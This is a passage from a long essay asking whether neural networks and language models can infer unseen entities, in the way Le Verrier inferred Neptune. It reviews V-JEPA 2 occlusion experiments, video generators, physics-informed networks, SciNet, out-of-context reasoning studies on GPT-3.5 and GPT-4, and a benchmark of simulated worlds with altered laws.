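| No ball drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the last view | 98 | 100 | 92 | 58 | 8 |

The other two sizes also lost the moving ball almost at once. After 0.27 seconds, the average $e$ was −0.030 with a hidden ball and −0.094 when there had never been one. The prediction therefore still contained a trace of the ball, but it was too weak to make the prediction look more like a scene with a ball than one without.

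This result is a problem for both the critic and V-JEPA's defenders. A network that merely extended recent patterns would act like the copying program, which kept the ball for longer than V-JEPA 2 did. V-JEPA 2 seems instead to fill the gap from its surroundings at the same instant, which show only background. Two more tests fit this reading. When the last frames of the clip showed the ball again, the prediction changed only in the time slot next to those frames. And when Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, as V-JEPA's training does, this version of the network kept the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two sizes did not. So the network can use earlier frames, but it rarely has to when most of the scene is visible.

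The predictor had information about the hidden ball that it did not use. When a ball went into a box that stayed in view, a linear probe of the encoder's activations detected whether the box contained a ball with at least 91% accuracy for the remaining 3.5 seconds. The same probe applied to the prediction detected the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The encoder processes all the frames of a clip together, so it may only have linked the closed box to the earlier frames where the ball went in, rather than carrying a memory of the ball from moment to moment.

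Cosmos, which works only from past frames, shows a clearer contrast between still and moving boxes. When the box stayed still, Cosmos favoured finding the ball in it over a control in which a ball left the picture just as the box closed. It did so in 97% of scenes after about one second and 87% after two. When the box moved with the ball inside, the figures were 53% and 23%. A system can succeed at the first task by remembering that a place contains a ball, but the second requires it to treat the ball as something that moves with its container, which neither Cosmos nor V-JEPA 2 did.

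Extra training changed this quickly. After 3,000 steps on rendered scenes with boxes, V-JEPA 2's predictor put the ball back in the box every time. This result is weakened by the fact that the same program produced the training and test scenes, though the predictor still succeeded in 85% to 97% of cases over backgrounds from natural video. By contrast, after further training on ordinary video, with a mixture of masks that included regions hidden partway through a clip, the predictor mostly placed a moving ball where it was last visible. It had learned that hidden objects stay still, as most do, and wrongly applied this to rolling balls.

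The same experiments raise doubts about IntPhys. With a fixed two-frame context, V-JEPA 2 scored 84.2% before the extra training and 93.3% after extra training on boxes. But extra training that didn't involve boxes raised the score to 94.3%, and even a set in which every object jumped to a random place in each frame raised it to 88.7%. Only the background persists in that set, so the network presumably improved on the permanence test by learning something else, such as how simple rendered shapes look. The original network's score also varied oddly with size, with the largest version scoring only 54.2%. The training sets ranked differently under another scoring rule, for which Xie and Alanwar couldn't reproduce the published scores. That is a reason for caution about both their comparison and the benchmark.

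All of the study's direct evidence about how V-JEPA 2 handles a hidden ball comes from videos made with one rendering program, using simple shapes and a single speed. The study does not include the same comparison on real footage of objects going out of view, or on networks with built-in memory.

### Changing the activations

With Othello, researchers altered the part of the activations that represented the board and checked that the network's moves changed to match. Comparable work on video is less complete. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each layer of V-JEPA 2's encoder to separate possible from impossible IntPhys clips. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers and jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through the encoder.

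Joseph and colleagues then suppressed attention between neighbouring parts of the video in the layers where the jump occurs. They checked three probes, one each for the direction a ball moves, impossible clips, and the contents of still photos.

| Attention suppressed | Direction ($R^2$) | Impossible clips | Still photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Between nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
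| Between nearby places and moments | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |

So the encoder needs to compare neighbouring frames to separate the clips. This is causal evidence, which probes alone don't provide, but it doesn't show what the comparison produces.

The researchers conclude that the encoder, unlike a video game's physics engine, has no compact physical variables that it reuses across tasks. They base this partly on the finding that the activations that reveal direction are nearly perpendicular to those that reveal impossibility. This seems to me a weak argument against reuse, because a network could compute "impossible" from the ball's direction and store the result separately.

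The table offers better support. Suppressing attention between nearby moments reduced the impossible-clip probe to chance but left direction mostly readable. The wider suppression made direction nearly unreadable but did less harm to the impossible-clip probe. The two abilities therefore seem to depend on partly different computations.

Joseph and colleagues also changed the direction that a probe read from the activations. Altering one component did almost nothing, but altering all the components their probes had found brought the reading within half a degree of the target. The ball was in view in these tests, and they measured the outcome with another probe. A more informative test would change a hidden ball's position in the activations and check whether V-JEPA 2 predicts that the ball will reappear in the new place. Neither they nor Xie and Alanwar tried this.

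### Mass and charge

A ball behind a screen was at least visible earlier. No frame ever shows an object's mass, but a collision can reveal it. If two balls meet head-on, momentum is conserved, so

$$\frac{m_2}{m_1} = -\frac{\Delta v_1}{\Delta v_2},$$

where $\Delta v$ is each ball's change in velocity. Suppose a ball moving at 2 units per second hits an identical-looking ball at rest. If the first ball stops and the second leaves at 2, their masses are equal. If the first bounces back at 1 and the second leaves at 1, the changes are −3 and 1, so the second ball is three times as heavy. Anyone who has watched this can predict the next collision, even though the balls still look the same.

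The collision determines only the ratio of the balls' masses, because balls ten times as heavy would move in the same way. Charge has a similar ambiguity. The force between two charged objects depends on the product of their charges, so reversing every sign leaves all the motions unchanged. A learner can find out which objects have the same charge, but not which of them people call positive.

*ComPhy* (2022) is a benchmark for this. According to *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), each problem has up to five objects, which are light or heavy and have a positive, negative or neutral charge. A system sees two-second reference clips of the objects interacting, then answers questions about a five-second clip of objects from the same set. *Intrinsic Physical Concepts Discovery with Object-Centric Predictive Models* (2023) quotes some of the questions, such as whether the cube is heavier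 than the cylinder and what would happen if the sphere had the opposite charge. The second question asks about an intervention, and a system can answer it without knowing which charges are positive and which are negative.

*ComPhy* tests for a posited property better than most permanence tests do, because objects that look the same can have different masses, and a model has to carry the value it infers from one clip to another. The paper reports that people infer such properties easily, but that the video-reasoning models of the time failed to capture them. Its own model, designed for the task, did identify them from interactions. *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos* (2024) adds real footage and a model with separate parts for perceiving objects, learning their properties, predicting their motion and reasoning in symbols. That model learns from videos paired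 with questions and answers, where wording such as "heavier" indicates that there is a property to find. *Intrinsic Physical Concepts Discovery with Object-Centric Predictive Models* comes closer to discovery, since its network represents each object separately and learns by predicting video.

Bordes and colleagues describe Physion++, a related benchmark, as extending an earlier test of physical prediction to more complex scenes. The failures reported in 2022 are too old to show how current video models would perform on either benchmark, but they suggest that a model can score well on visible motion without being able to infer mass.

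### Video generators

Networks that generate video have to draw what happens next, so researchers can check the result against a physical law. Suppose a generator trains on clips of balls rolling at constant speeds between 1 and 2. If it has learned the rule $x_t = x_0 + vt$, it should correctly continue a clip of a ball rolling at 3. If it copies the most similar training case, the ball will slow to about 2. Esmati and colleagues cite experiments by Kang and colleagues, and newer ones by Huberman and colleagues, in which video generators imitated the nearest training case instead of extending basic mechanics beyond their training range, and larger models had the same problem.

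This shows that those generators hadn't learned a general law, but it is weaker evidence about whether they can infer hidden things, because the speed of a rolling ball is visible in any two frames. Someone could also correctly posit a hidden planet and still be wrong about how gravity works at greater distances.

*Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests the question more directly. The researchers asked video generators for scenes in which, for example, a cat jumps onto a bed while the camera is turned away, so that the cat should be on the bed when the camera returns. Across 9,600 videos from 23 generators, those that failed usually resumed the event from where it was when the camera turned away. The generators did worse on changes that happen in place, such as a change in an object's condition, than on changes of position. Larger models didn't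 do better here either. When the Wan generator grew from 1.3 billion to 14 billion parameters, its score for the state of returning objects fell from 0.66 to 0.62.

These generators bring the cat back, so they retain something about it. But a useful hidden state also has to let the cat change while no frame shows it, and they mostly fail at this. The frozen ball in V-JEPA 2's predictions, after the model's extra training on ordinary video, is a similar error.

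A language model that accepts video scores most of the results. *World Observer* (2026) objects that such a model can rate whether an object's return looks natural but can't verify where the object went while it was hidden. Lu and colleagues checked their automatic scores against 2,547 human verdicts. This helps with errors of judgement but doesn't supply the true hidden path, because a generated scene has no such path beyond what the prompt implies.

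A generator might also represent things that it doesn't draw. To test this, Esmati and colleagues took real benchmark clips and ran three generators backwards, from the finished clip towards the random noise from which generation starts. They recorded the activations along the way and trained linear probes on them to separate possible from impossible clips. The probes of the best generator were right 81% of the time on average across IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. Probes of the compressed video that the generators take as input were right only half the time, so the generators must compute the distinction themselves.

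But these generators process a whole clip at once, so their activations could encode that a ball present in an early frame is missing from a late one without representing the ball in between. Researchers could test whether the activations represent the hidden ball by ending the clips while it is still behind the screen and probing for its position.

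## Whether the learner or its designer adds the hidden entity

The video networks were not designed to look for hidden bodies. Other researchers have built networks to infer the motion or properties of unseen things from the motion of visible ones. Some do well at tasks close to Le Verrier's, but their designers supplied a good deal of information in advance, such as how many bodies were missing or which laws the bodies obeyed. This affects how much of the discovery of a hidden entity can be attributed to the network.

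### Training on the hidden paths

The network given the most help is trained on the true paths of the hidden entities it must later infer. Gong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Inference under Hidden Agents*, simulated particles joined by springs, charged particles, and oscillators that influence one another's rhythm (the Kuramoto model). The network takes the paths of five visible "agents" and outputs the paths of one to five hidden ones. During training, the researchers use the complete record to adjust the network so that its hidden paths move closer to the true ones. The architecture has one place for each hidden agent, which fixes their number in advance. A second network, also trained on complete records, estimates which agents interact, and the first uses that estimate to improve its paths.

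With one hidden agent in the spring system, the mean squared error for the hidden path was 0.0021, and the model correctly identified whether the hidden agent was connected to a given visible one 98% of the time. With five hidden agents, the error rose to 0.0088 and the accuracy fell to 76%. Accuracy for connections between two of these hidden agents was only 57%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

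Gong and colleagues also removed the true hidden paths from training in a simpler version of the system, again on springs, so that the hidden part was trained only on errors in predicting the visible agents. With one hidden agent, the error of the hidden path rose from 0.0025 to about 0.4. The visible predictions also got worse, with an error of about 0.0002, compared with 0.00002 for a network that ignored the hidden agent. Training therefore failed even at the task it was supposed to optimise, so this may not be another case of visible data leaving a hidden thing undetermined, and a better training method might do much better. The researchers rightly say that their result doesn't show the task to be impossible.

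### A place for one unseen mass

Meltzer, Eidnes and Stasik (2026), in *Learning partially observed systems with neural Hamiltonian ordinary differential equations*, trained networks without showing them the hidden path, and with more success. They replaced that information with physics. In a system without friction, a single function $H$, the total energy, determines all the motion:

$$\dot q = \frac{\partial H}{\partial p}, \qquad \dot p = -\frac{\partial H}{\partial q},$$

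where $q$ stands for the positions, $p$ for the momenta, and a dot for the rate of change. A network learns $H$. A numerical solver then uses these equations to move every mass forward from its starting state, including one that no sensor records. The training objective compares only the visible masses with the data:

$$\mathcal L = \frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\lVert \hat x_{\text{vis}}(t_i) - x_{\text{vis}}(t_i)\rVert^2.$$

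The hidden mass therefore affects the objective only through its influence on the others.

The table gives median squared errors for two systems with one hidden mass each: a triangle of masses joined by non-linear springs, and three bodies that attract one another by gravity. The long test is 20 times as long as the short one. The "potential energy" model is given the masses and the formula for kinetic energy, so it learns only the rest of $H$. The "total energy" model learns all of $H$. The "no energy rule" model has the same place for a hidden mass, but a network outputs the rates of change directly.

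| System | Model | Visible, short | Hidden, short | Visible, long | Hidden, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Potential energy | $9.4\times10^{-10}$ | $8.0\times10^{-10}$ | 0.00024 | 0.00042 |
| Triangle | Total energy | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.0029 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| Triangle | No energy rule | $9.4\times10^{-7}$ | 0.039 | 14 | 474 |
| Three bodies | Potential energy | $5.7\times10^{-8}$ | $6.0\times10^{-8}$ | 0.00028 | 0.00019 |
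| Three bodies | Total energy | 0.0066 | 0.060 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Three bodies | No energy rule | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.94 | 4.1 |

In the short test on the triangle, the model without an energy rule had a typical error (the square root of its squared error) of about 0.001 for the visible masses and 0.2 for the hidden one. So a network can include a variable for a hidden mass, predict the visible masses almost perfectly for a while, and still be wrong about where the hidden mass is. In the long test, the model's predictions for the visible masses failed too, probably in part because the misplaced hidden mass was pulling on them.

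The researchers gave every model the hidden mass's true starting position and momentum, which is a large qualification to these results. They withheld this information only in a simpler system, arranged like the earlier pair of blocks on springs, with the second mass hidden. There, an additional network inferred the hidden mass's starting state from the first few positions of the visible mass. Predictions for the visible mass were accurate, but the inferred position of the hidden mass was not necessarily the real one.

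Meltzer and colleagues explain why with a short derivation. The force on the visible mass depends on how far the spring between the two masses is stretched beyond its natural length. If the visible mass is at 0.5, the hidden mass is at 1.2 and the natural length is 0.6, the stretch is 0.1. It is still 0.1 if the hidden mass is at 1.3 and the natural length is 0.7. Shifting the hidden mass and lengthening the spring by the same amount therefore leaves the visible motion unchanged, so watching the visible mass for longer wouldn't reveal the hidden mass's position. As with the hidden mass that earlier dropped out of the equations, the researchers would need extra information, such as the spring's natural length.

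### Weighing the planets

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), all the bodies are visible, but their masses are hidden. The input is NASA's record of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, over 30 years. The training target is each body's acceleration, and no masses appear in the data. The network computes the acceleration of body $i$ as

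$$\mathbf a_i = \frac{1}{v_i}\sum_{j\neq i} f(v_i, v_j, \mathbf r_{ij}), \qquad f(v_j, v_i, \mathbf r_{ji}) = -f(v_i, v_j, \mathbf r_{ij}),$$

where $\mathbf r_{ij}$ is the displacement between two bodies, $f$ is a neural network, and $v_i$ is one adjustable number per body. Dividing by $v_i$ builds in Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, and the sign rule builds in his third, that forces between two bodies are equal and opposite. Training adjusts $f$ and the 30 values of $v_i$ other than the Sun's, which the researchers set to 1.

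The learned values differed from the true masses by 9.1% on average. A search program then tested more than a hundred million formulas against the outputs of $f$, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravity. After the researchers replaced $f$ with that formula and fitted the masses again, the average error fell to 1.6%.

The errors were largest for the bodies whose masses are hardest to infer from motion. A body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration under gravity, so its mass can be inferred only from its pull on other bodies. Mercury and Venus have no moons to show this pull, and the network estimated their masses poorly. The transformers trained on simulated orbits had the same problem.

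Lemos and colleagues recovered a hidden property and a law from real observations. But they had specified in advance that each body has one hidden number, that this number divides the force, and that forces act between pairs of bodies. If someone removed Neptune from the data, the network would have 30 bodies instead of 31, and training could not add another. It could only adjust the masses and the force law to reduce the resulting errors, much as astronomers before Le Verrier considered changing the law of gravity.

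### Compressing observations

Two older systems had less physics built in. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes one of them, SciNet. One part of the network compresses observations into a few latent numbers (the bottleneck), and another answers a question from those numbers alone. For a pendulum with friction, SciNet receives 50 positions and predicts where the pendulum will be at a given time. The only training target is the correct position.

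| Task | Latents supplied | Latents needed | What they represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 2 | Frequency and damping |
| Collision of two particles | 1 | 1 | Total angular momentum |
| One quantum bit | 0 to 5 | 2 | Its quantum state |
| Two quantum bits | 0 to 9 | 6 | Their joint state |
| Sun and Mars seen from Earth | 2 | 2 | Angles seen from the Sun |

For the quantum bits, the researchers trained a separate network for each number of latents and looked for the point where the error dropped. The numbers they found, two and six, match quantum theory, though the networks received only the probabilities of measurement results.

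In the solar system example, the network was given the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth, and its latents turned out to be combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun. The result attracted attention because the network seemed to repeat Copernicus's step of putting the Sun at the centre. However, much of that step came from the researchers' requirement that each latent change by a constant amount at every time step. They had simulated circular orbits, on which the angles seen from the Sun change in exactly that way.

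Probably nothing in this example was hidden, either. Earth's direction from the Sun is the opposite of the Sun's direction from Earth, so the input already contained one of the two angles, offset by half a turn. The other angle follows from the input by geometry, because a line of sight from Earth meets Mars's larger circular orbit at only one point. SciNet found better coordinates for its input, which is useful in physics, but it didn't infer another entity behind the input.

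*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) extends this approach by learning the latents at the same time as the equations that govern them. For motion under gravity, the latents were combinations of distance and the rate at which distance changes. The paper also notes a limit of an earlier program, Sir Isaac, whose hidden variable for gravity was defined only up to a power, so if one version of the variable fits, its square can also fit with a different equation.

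Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from video and tried to find how many variables a system has. Such methods are rare, since according to *Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data* (2023) the vast majority of data-driven models of discovery rely on people already knowing the variables. A network receives two consecutive frames and predicts the next two, passing the information through 64 or 8,192 latent numbers. That is far more than a pendulum needs, so the latents for all the frames lie on a much lower-dimensional surface. Its dimension $d$ shows in how quickly the number of neighbours of a point grows with the search radius $r$:

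$$N(r) \propto r^{d}.$$

Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a curve, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by 16 in four dimensions. The estimated number of dimensions was four for a double pendulum with rigid arms and six for one with an elastic arm, both correct. The researchers then trained a second network to compress the 64 latents to the number estimated for each system.

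The researchers partly determined the count themselves by rounding each estimate to the nearest even number, because they assumed that every position comes with a velocity. An estimate of 5.2 would become 6. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) uses the same two steps but rounds to the nearest whole number and also requires the variables to change smoothly.

The variables are "hidden" in that no pixel shows an angle or a speed, but two frames of a double pendulum contain enough information to calculate all four. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024), which builds on this method, makes explicit the assumption that each input corresponds to exactly one state of the system. An unseen body breaks that assumption because the same two frames could occur with the body in different places.

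### Filling a slot and adding one

A network fills a slot when its designer has provided a place for a hidden entity and training finds the value. It should count as adding a slot only if the number of hidden entities is not fixed in advance and the network determines that number from the evidence, through its own objective.

One way to arrange this is to provide more latents than necessary and charge for their use. SciNet does so for the pendulum, using a standard method in which each latent is a noisy number with mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$. In its usual form, training minimises

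$$\text{prediction error} + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - \ln\sigma_i^2 - 1\right).$$

A latent that always has mean 0 and spread 1 carries no information and adds no penalty. One whose mean is either 1 or −1, with a spread of 0.1, adds a penalty of about 2.3 before multiplying by $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.001$, as in the pendulum example, using that latent lowers the total loss only if it reduces the prediction error by more than 0.0023. SciNet used two of its three latents and set the third to zero.

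In effect, the data and the penalty together determined that the network used two of its three available latents. It doesn't seem important that the designers supplied the third and training switched it off, rather than the network starting with two and considering another. The Apperception Engine also determines whether an extra object or an invented predicate is worth adding, by counting symbols. A stronger objection is that the result depends on $\beta$, which people set. If they set it high enough, the network will also drop the pendulum's damping.

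The number of latents also doesn't determine the number of objects. Four variables can describe two bodies moving along a line, each with a position and a velocity, or one body moving on a table. Iten and colleagues prove that a network with a smooth decoder needs at least one latent for each independent quantity in the observations that is relevant to the questions, but the proof doesn't determine how to divide those quantities among objects. Le Verrier's conclusion was more specific because he assigned his extra numbers to one more body that obeyed the same law as the others.

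Gong and colleagues ran a test closer to his. The system had to determine the number of hidden agents, which ranged from zero to five. The researchers applied a model built for each number and picked the one that best predicted the visible agents. The table shows how often this gave the right number. Guessing would be right 17% of the time.

| True number of hidden agents | Springs | Charged particles | Kuramoto |
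|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 92.3% | 87.5% |
| 3 | 88.8% | 69.1% | 36.7% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 45.5% | 24.7% |

The top row is encouraging because the procedure seldom invented an agent when none was missing, which was Le Verrier's mistake with Vulcan. But the published accuracies don't show how often it missed hidden agents altogether rather than, say, finding three of four. The models had also all been trained on the true paths of hidden agents, so the procedure was choosing among prepared answers, whereas Le Verrier had never been shown the orbit of a missing planet.

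In another experiment, without such a choice, the researchers gave a model places for two hidden agents and then put up to three more in the spring system. The model's fixed architecture could not add places for the extra agents, and its error on the original two rose to between 0.012 and 0.015. The paper gives the error without extra agents as 0.0049, but its main results list 0.0032 for two hidden agents and 0.0049 for three, so the exact size of the increase is unclear. As the number of extra agents rose from one to three, accuracy about the connections between visible agents fell from 92% to 77%.

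### Parameter estimation or inherited theory

On a strict reading, a network that only finds values for variables its designer supplied is doing parameter estimation. Finding 30 masses for a solar system when the laws of motion are given is like finding the slope of a line, on a larger scale, and nobody would say that a line-fitting program posits slopes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* supports a version of this view, saying that predictive models generally work within a representation fixed by people, and that getting a machine to change its own representational language and invent concepts its designers did not specify is still an unsolved problem.

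The opposing reading is that scientists inherit the form of their theories too. Lemos and colleagues argue that nobody can discover a theory without some prior assumptions, such as the concepts of space and time that equations of motion require. Le Verrier assumed even more, since he used Newton's whole theory, including the law of gravity that their network had to find. So if prior assumptions disqualify the network from having posited a hidden entity itself, they seem to disqualify Le Verrier as well.

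I think the second reading is right about prior structure, but it leaves out the alternatives Le Verrier had to consider. He could have blamed the observations or the law of gravity. In the counting test, every available answer was a number of agents of a familiar kind, so no model could conclude that the springs obeyed a different law. A learner that chose between an extra body and a new law would do more than fill in a number, even if people had supplied the language for both.

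Defenders of networks can also point out that a large general network doesn't need a variable designated for the hidden entity. It has many activations with no assigned meaning, and any group of them could come to represent that entity. The transformers that separated five merged processes are the best example so far. The researchers used the known number of processes to interpret the transformers, but the transformers had to find the separation themselves.

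A network needs more than spare capacity, though. In the triangle of springs, every model in the table had a place for the hidden mass and was given its starting position. Yet in the short test, the squared error for that mass was about 50 million times larger for the model without an energy rule than for the one with known masses and a learned potential energy. The designers had supplied the laws that made the difference, so a general network would need to learn something equivalent from its training data.

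It might do so from systems in which everything is visible. Gong and colleagues describe earlier work by Alet and colleagues, who trained a model of how objects interact and supplied the true connections. They then used the model to estimate an unseen object by adjusting that object's starting state. This is close to Le Verrier's procedure, except that he also had to decide that there was an unseen planet to look for.

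## Whether language models name new entities or pick known ones

A language model's training text describes Neptune, electrons, genes and forces, and explains what scientists use them for, whereas a network trained only on the paths of particles has no access to what people already believe about hidden bodies. If a chatbot explains the movement of a compass needle by a magnetic field, the explanation is correct, but people posited the field and wrote about it first. Fluent use of such a term is therefore no evidence that the model could have inferred the entity. Learning about an entity from others isn't a defect in the model, since most people who talk about electrons learned of them the same way.

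Freeborn leaves language models out of his account of deep learning, partly because they raise two questions that need different evidence. One is whether a model understands human language, and the other is whether that gives it any understanding of the world. If a model writes correct sentences about electrons, that is good evidence that it has learned how people write about electrons, but weaker evidence that it has learned about electrons themselves.

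### A city known only by its distances

One way around the problem is to hide a fact from a model and scatter indirect evidence for it across many training examples. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to answer questions such as how far "City 50337" is from Sydney (about 16,900 km). City 50337 was Paris, but no training example named it. Four other numbers stood for São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Each of the 25,225 training examples, 5,045 per hidden city, gave the distance or compass direction between one hidden city and one known city. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so the model couldn't just pick a near neighbour, and the researchers added noise to keep the distances from matching memorised ones.

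The distance $d$ to a known city $k$ depends on the hidden city's latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\lambda$:

$$d = R\arccos\big(\sin\varphi\,\sin\varphi_k + \cos\varphi\,\cos\varphi_k\,\cos(\lambda-\lambda_k)\big),$$

where $R$ is the Earth's radius. One distance puts the hidden city somewhere on a circle around the known one. A second distance leaves at most two points, and a third usually decides between them. No single distance gives the answer away, so the model had to combine several examples.

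After training, Treutlein and colleagues asked the models about the hidden cities without putting any of the training examples in the prompt. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They gave the right answer a probability of 57% when asked about a common local food, with wrong options from neighbouring countries. The researchers call this inductive out-of-context reasoning, in which a model infers a hidden value from many training examples and then uses it to answer questions of a different form.

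A model might answer "Paris" to any question about an unknown city, so for most of their tests the researchers also measured how often the right answer to one question came up in reply to other questions of the same type. The models consistently beat this baseline for cities.

In another task, each training example was a single coin flip, and the models had to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time. This takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models' answers were often wrong, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin. From these probabilities alone, the researchers could tell which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had trained on.

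In a third task, each regular example gave one input and one output of a function with a meaningless six-letter name. The models could define most of the simple functions, such as $x+14$, and even $x+883$, which can't be common in training text. They could also find an input from its output. They struggled with functions that both multiply and add, and they beat the baseline by only 6% when they had to apply one function to the result of another.

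The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning it or letting it reason in writing. It essentially failed on the cities and the coins. This makes it unlikely that the fine-tuned models were recalling examples and working out the city on the spot. The fine-tuned models had thousands of examples, and the researchers did not try to improve the prompts, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning is a better way to learn in general. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found that learning from the prompt can generalise more flexibly than fine-tuning when both use the same data.

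GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both, so current models might well do better still.

### Finding a position and recognising Paris

Paris was already in GPT-3.5's ontology, along with its country and its food, so a critic can say that the model only recognised a familiar city from a partial description and didn't posit anything. The label "City 50337" also indicated that there was one hidden thing, that it was a city, and which examples had to do with it. Le Verrier's observations had no such label when he posited Neptune.

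The critic is right about the name, but to predict the distances, a model needs the latitude and longitude of a place whose location no training example gives. This is similar to working out Neptune's direction in the sky. Calling that place Paris is a further step that depends on earlier training text. Researchers could test the two steps separately by choosing a point in the empty South Atlantic as the hidden place. A model that had inferred a position should still predict distances and give rough coordinates, while one that had only matched the evidence to a famous city would wrongly name a city.

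One published result gives some support to the critic. The models' average error was 283 km for known cities at least 2,000 km away, but they did worse on nearer ones. A person who had marked City 50337 on a map could see that Brussels is close to it. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble producing distances shorter than any in their training data. That is plausible, but it would still mean that the models couldn't use the inferred position for every purpose.

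Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested five language models in *Generalization or Hallucination?* and traced both correct and false conclusions from newly learned facts to the same mechanism. In this mechanism, a model associates concepts whether or not a causal link connects them. So once a model associates City 50337 with Paris, it could link the city to France and its food without using the city's position.

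### A hidden choice without a name

Treutlein and colleagues designed one task in which the hidden thing has no label. For each model, they picked two of five functions, such as $x-1$ and $3x$. Each training document applied one of the two, chosen at random, to three numbers. In one document, −26, −96 and 93 became −78, −288 and 279. No document mentioned functions or indicated that there were two.

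Before the first answer in that document, the best prediction gives −27 and −78 equal probability. Once −78 has appeared, the function must be $3x$, which determines the other two answers. To predict well, a model therefore has to keep track of which function is in use, much as the small transformers trained on hidden Markov models kept track of belief states. The fine-tuned models matched the training data almost perfectly.

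The models were much worse at reporting what they had learned. When asked to pick out the exact set of functions from a list of all five, they beat the baseline but still did poorly. They also beat the baseline when asked how many functions there were.

This task comes closer to a new posit than the cities do, because the model had to find from the data alone that something unseen was switching between two rules. But both rules were ordinary arithmetic, and the question about them listed the candidates. The result is more like finding another planet, which is a new example of a known kind of thing, than introducing a new concept such as force.

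Later experiments have mostly extended this kind of inference to a model's own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes models that learned from examples to choose the risky option and then called themselves risky when asked. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) mentions a model that learned to give nineteenth-century names for birds and then behaved more generally as if it came from that century.

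*Out-of-Context Abduction* (Imran, Lamb and Atkinson, 2025) studies inference to the best explanation, which philosophers call abduction. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no examples of these behaviours. The researchers then showed the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of the chatbots, for example by answering in German, and asked for its name. It could infer the name only for Pangolin. After a conversation full of words beginning with vowels, it was less likely to call itself Axolotl than with no conversation. Even with Pangolin, the model picked from chatbots that the training data had already named and described.

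### Worlds with altered laws

Other researchers build simulated worlds whose laws differ from ours and let a language model experiment in them, so that it can't just recall the answer. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) uses 22 such worlds. The model places particles and chooses when to measure where they go. After at most 16 rounds, it submits an explanation in words and a program that predicts the motion. It passes if the program's scaled error is below 10% and another language model, using an expert's marking scheme, gives the explanation at least 9 out of 10. The table shows five of the eleven models tested.

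| Model | Average explanation score (0 to 1) | Worlds passed in one attempt | Worlds passed within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |

One of these worlds directly tests positing. It has twenty visible particles, ten hidden ones that attract the others, and five probes that the model controls. The prompt doesn't mention hidden particles. According to Wiemann and colleagues, even the best models consistently failed in worlds with hidden structure like this. In one attempt they published, GPT-5.5 explained the motion by a pull towards the centre that grows with distance, together with attraction from the visible particles. The grader gave this explanation 2 out of 10, mainly because it missed the hidden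 particles. Its predictions were also far off.

The answer was less foolish than that mark suggests. In this two-dimensional world, a particle's pull is proportional to $1/r$. Suppose the hidden particles were spread evenly over a disc. The number within a distance $r$ of the centre would be proportional to $r^2$, and those further out would cancel, so the total pull would be

$$F \propto \frac{r^2}{r} = r,$$

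which is the form GPT-5.5 proposed. It had described roughly what an even cloud of hidden matter would do, but as a force with no bodies behind it. Ten separate particles are much lumpier than an even cloud, which may be one reason its predictions failed. Le Verrier faced a similar choice over Uranus, and he chose a body.

A high mark doesn't guarantee that the model has found the right entities, either. In another world, space itself pushes everything outwards while a heavy central particle pulls inwards. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly gave the acceleration as $-A/r + Br$ and the grader awarded full marks, even though the model attributed both terms to the central particle. The model could place only the probes, so it couldn't have moved the central particle to see whether the outward push moved with it. No experiment available to the model could have distinguished its explanation from the correct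 one.

These worlds are also less foreign than they sound, because physicists have written at length about dark matter, the ether and extra dimensions. A model that succeeds may therefore be recognising a known kind of thing in an unfamiliar place. That would still be an achievement like Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune, and it would be much harder to explain as memory than naming Paris.

### Scores for newer models

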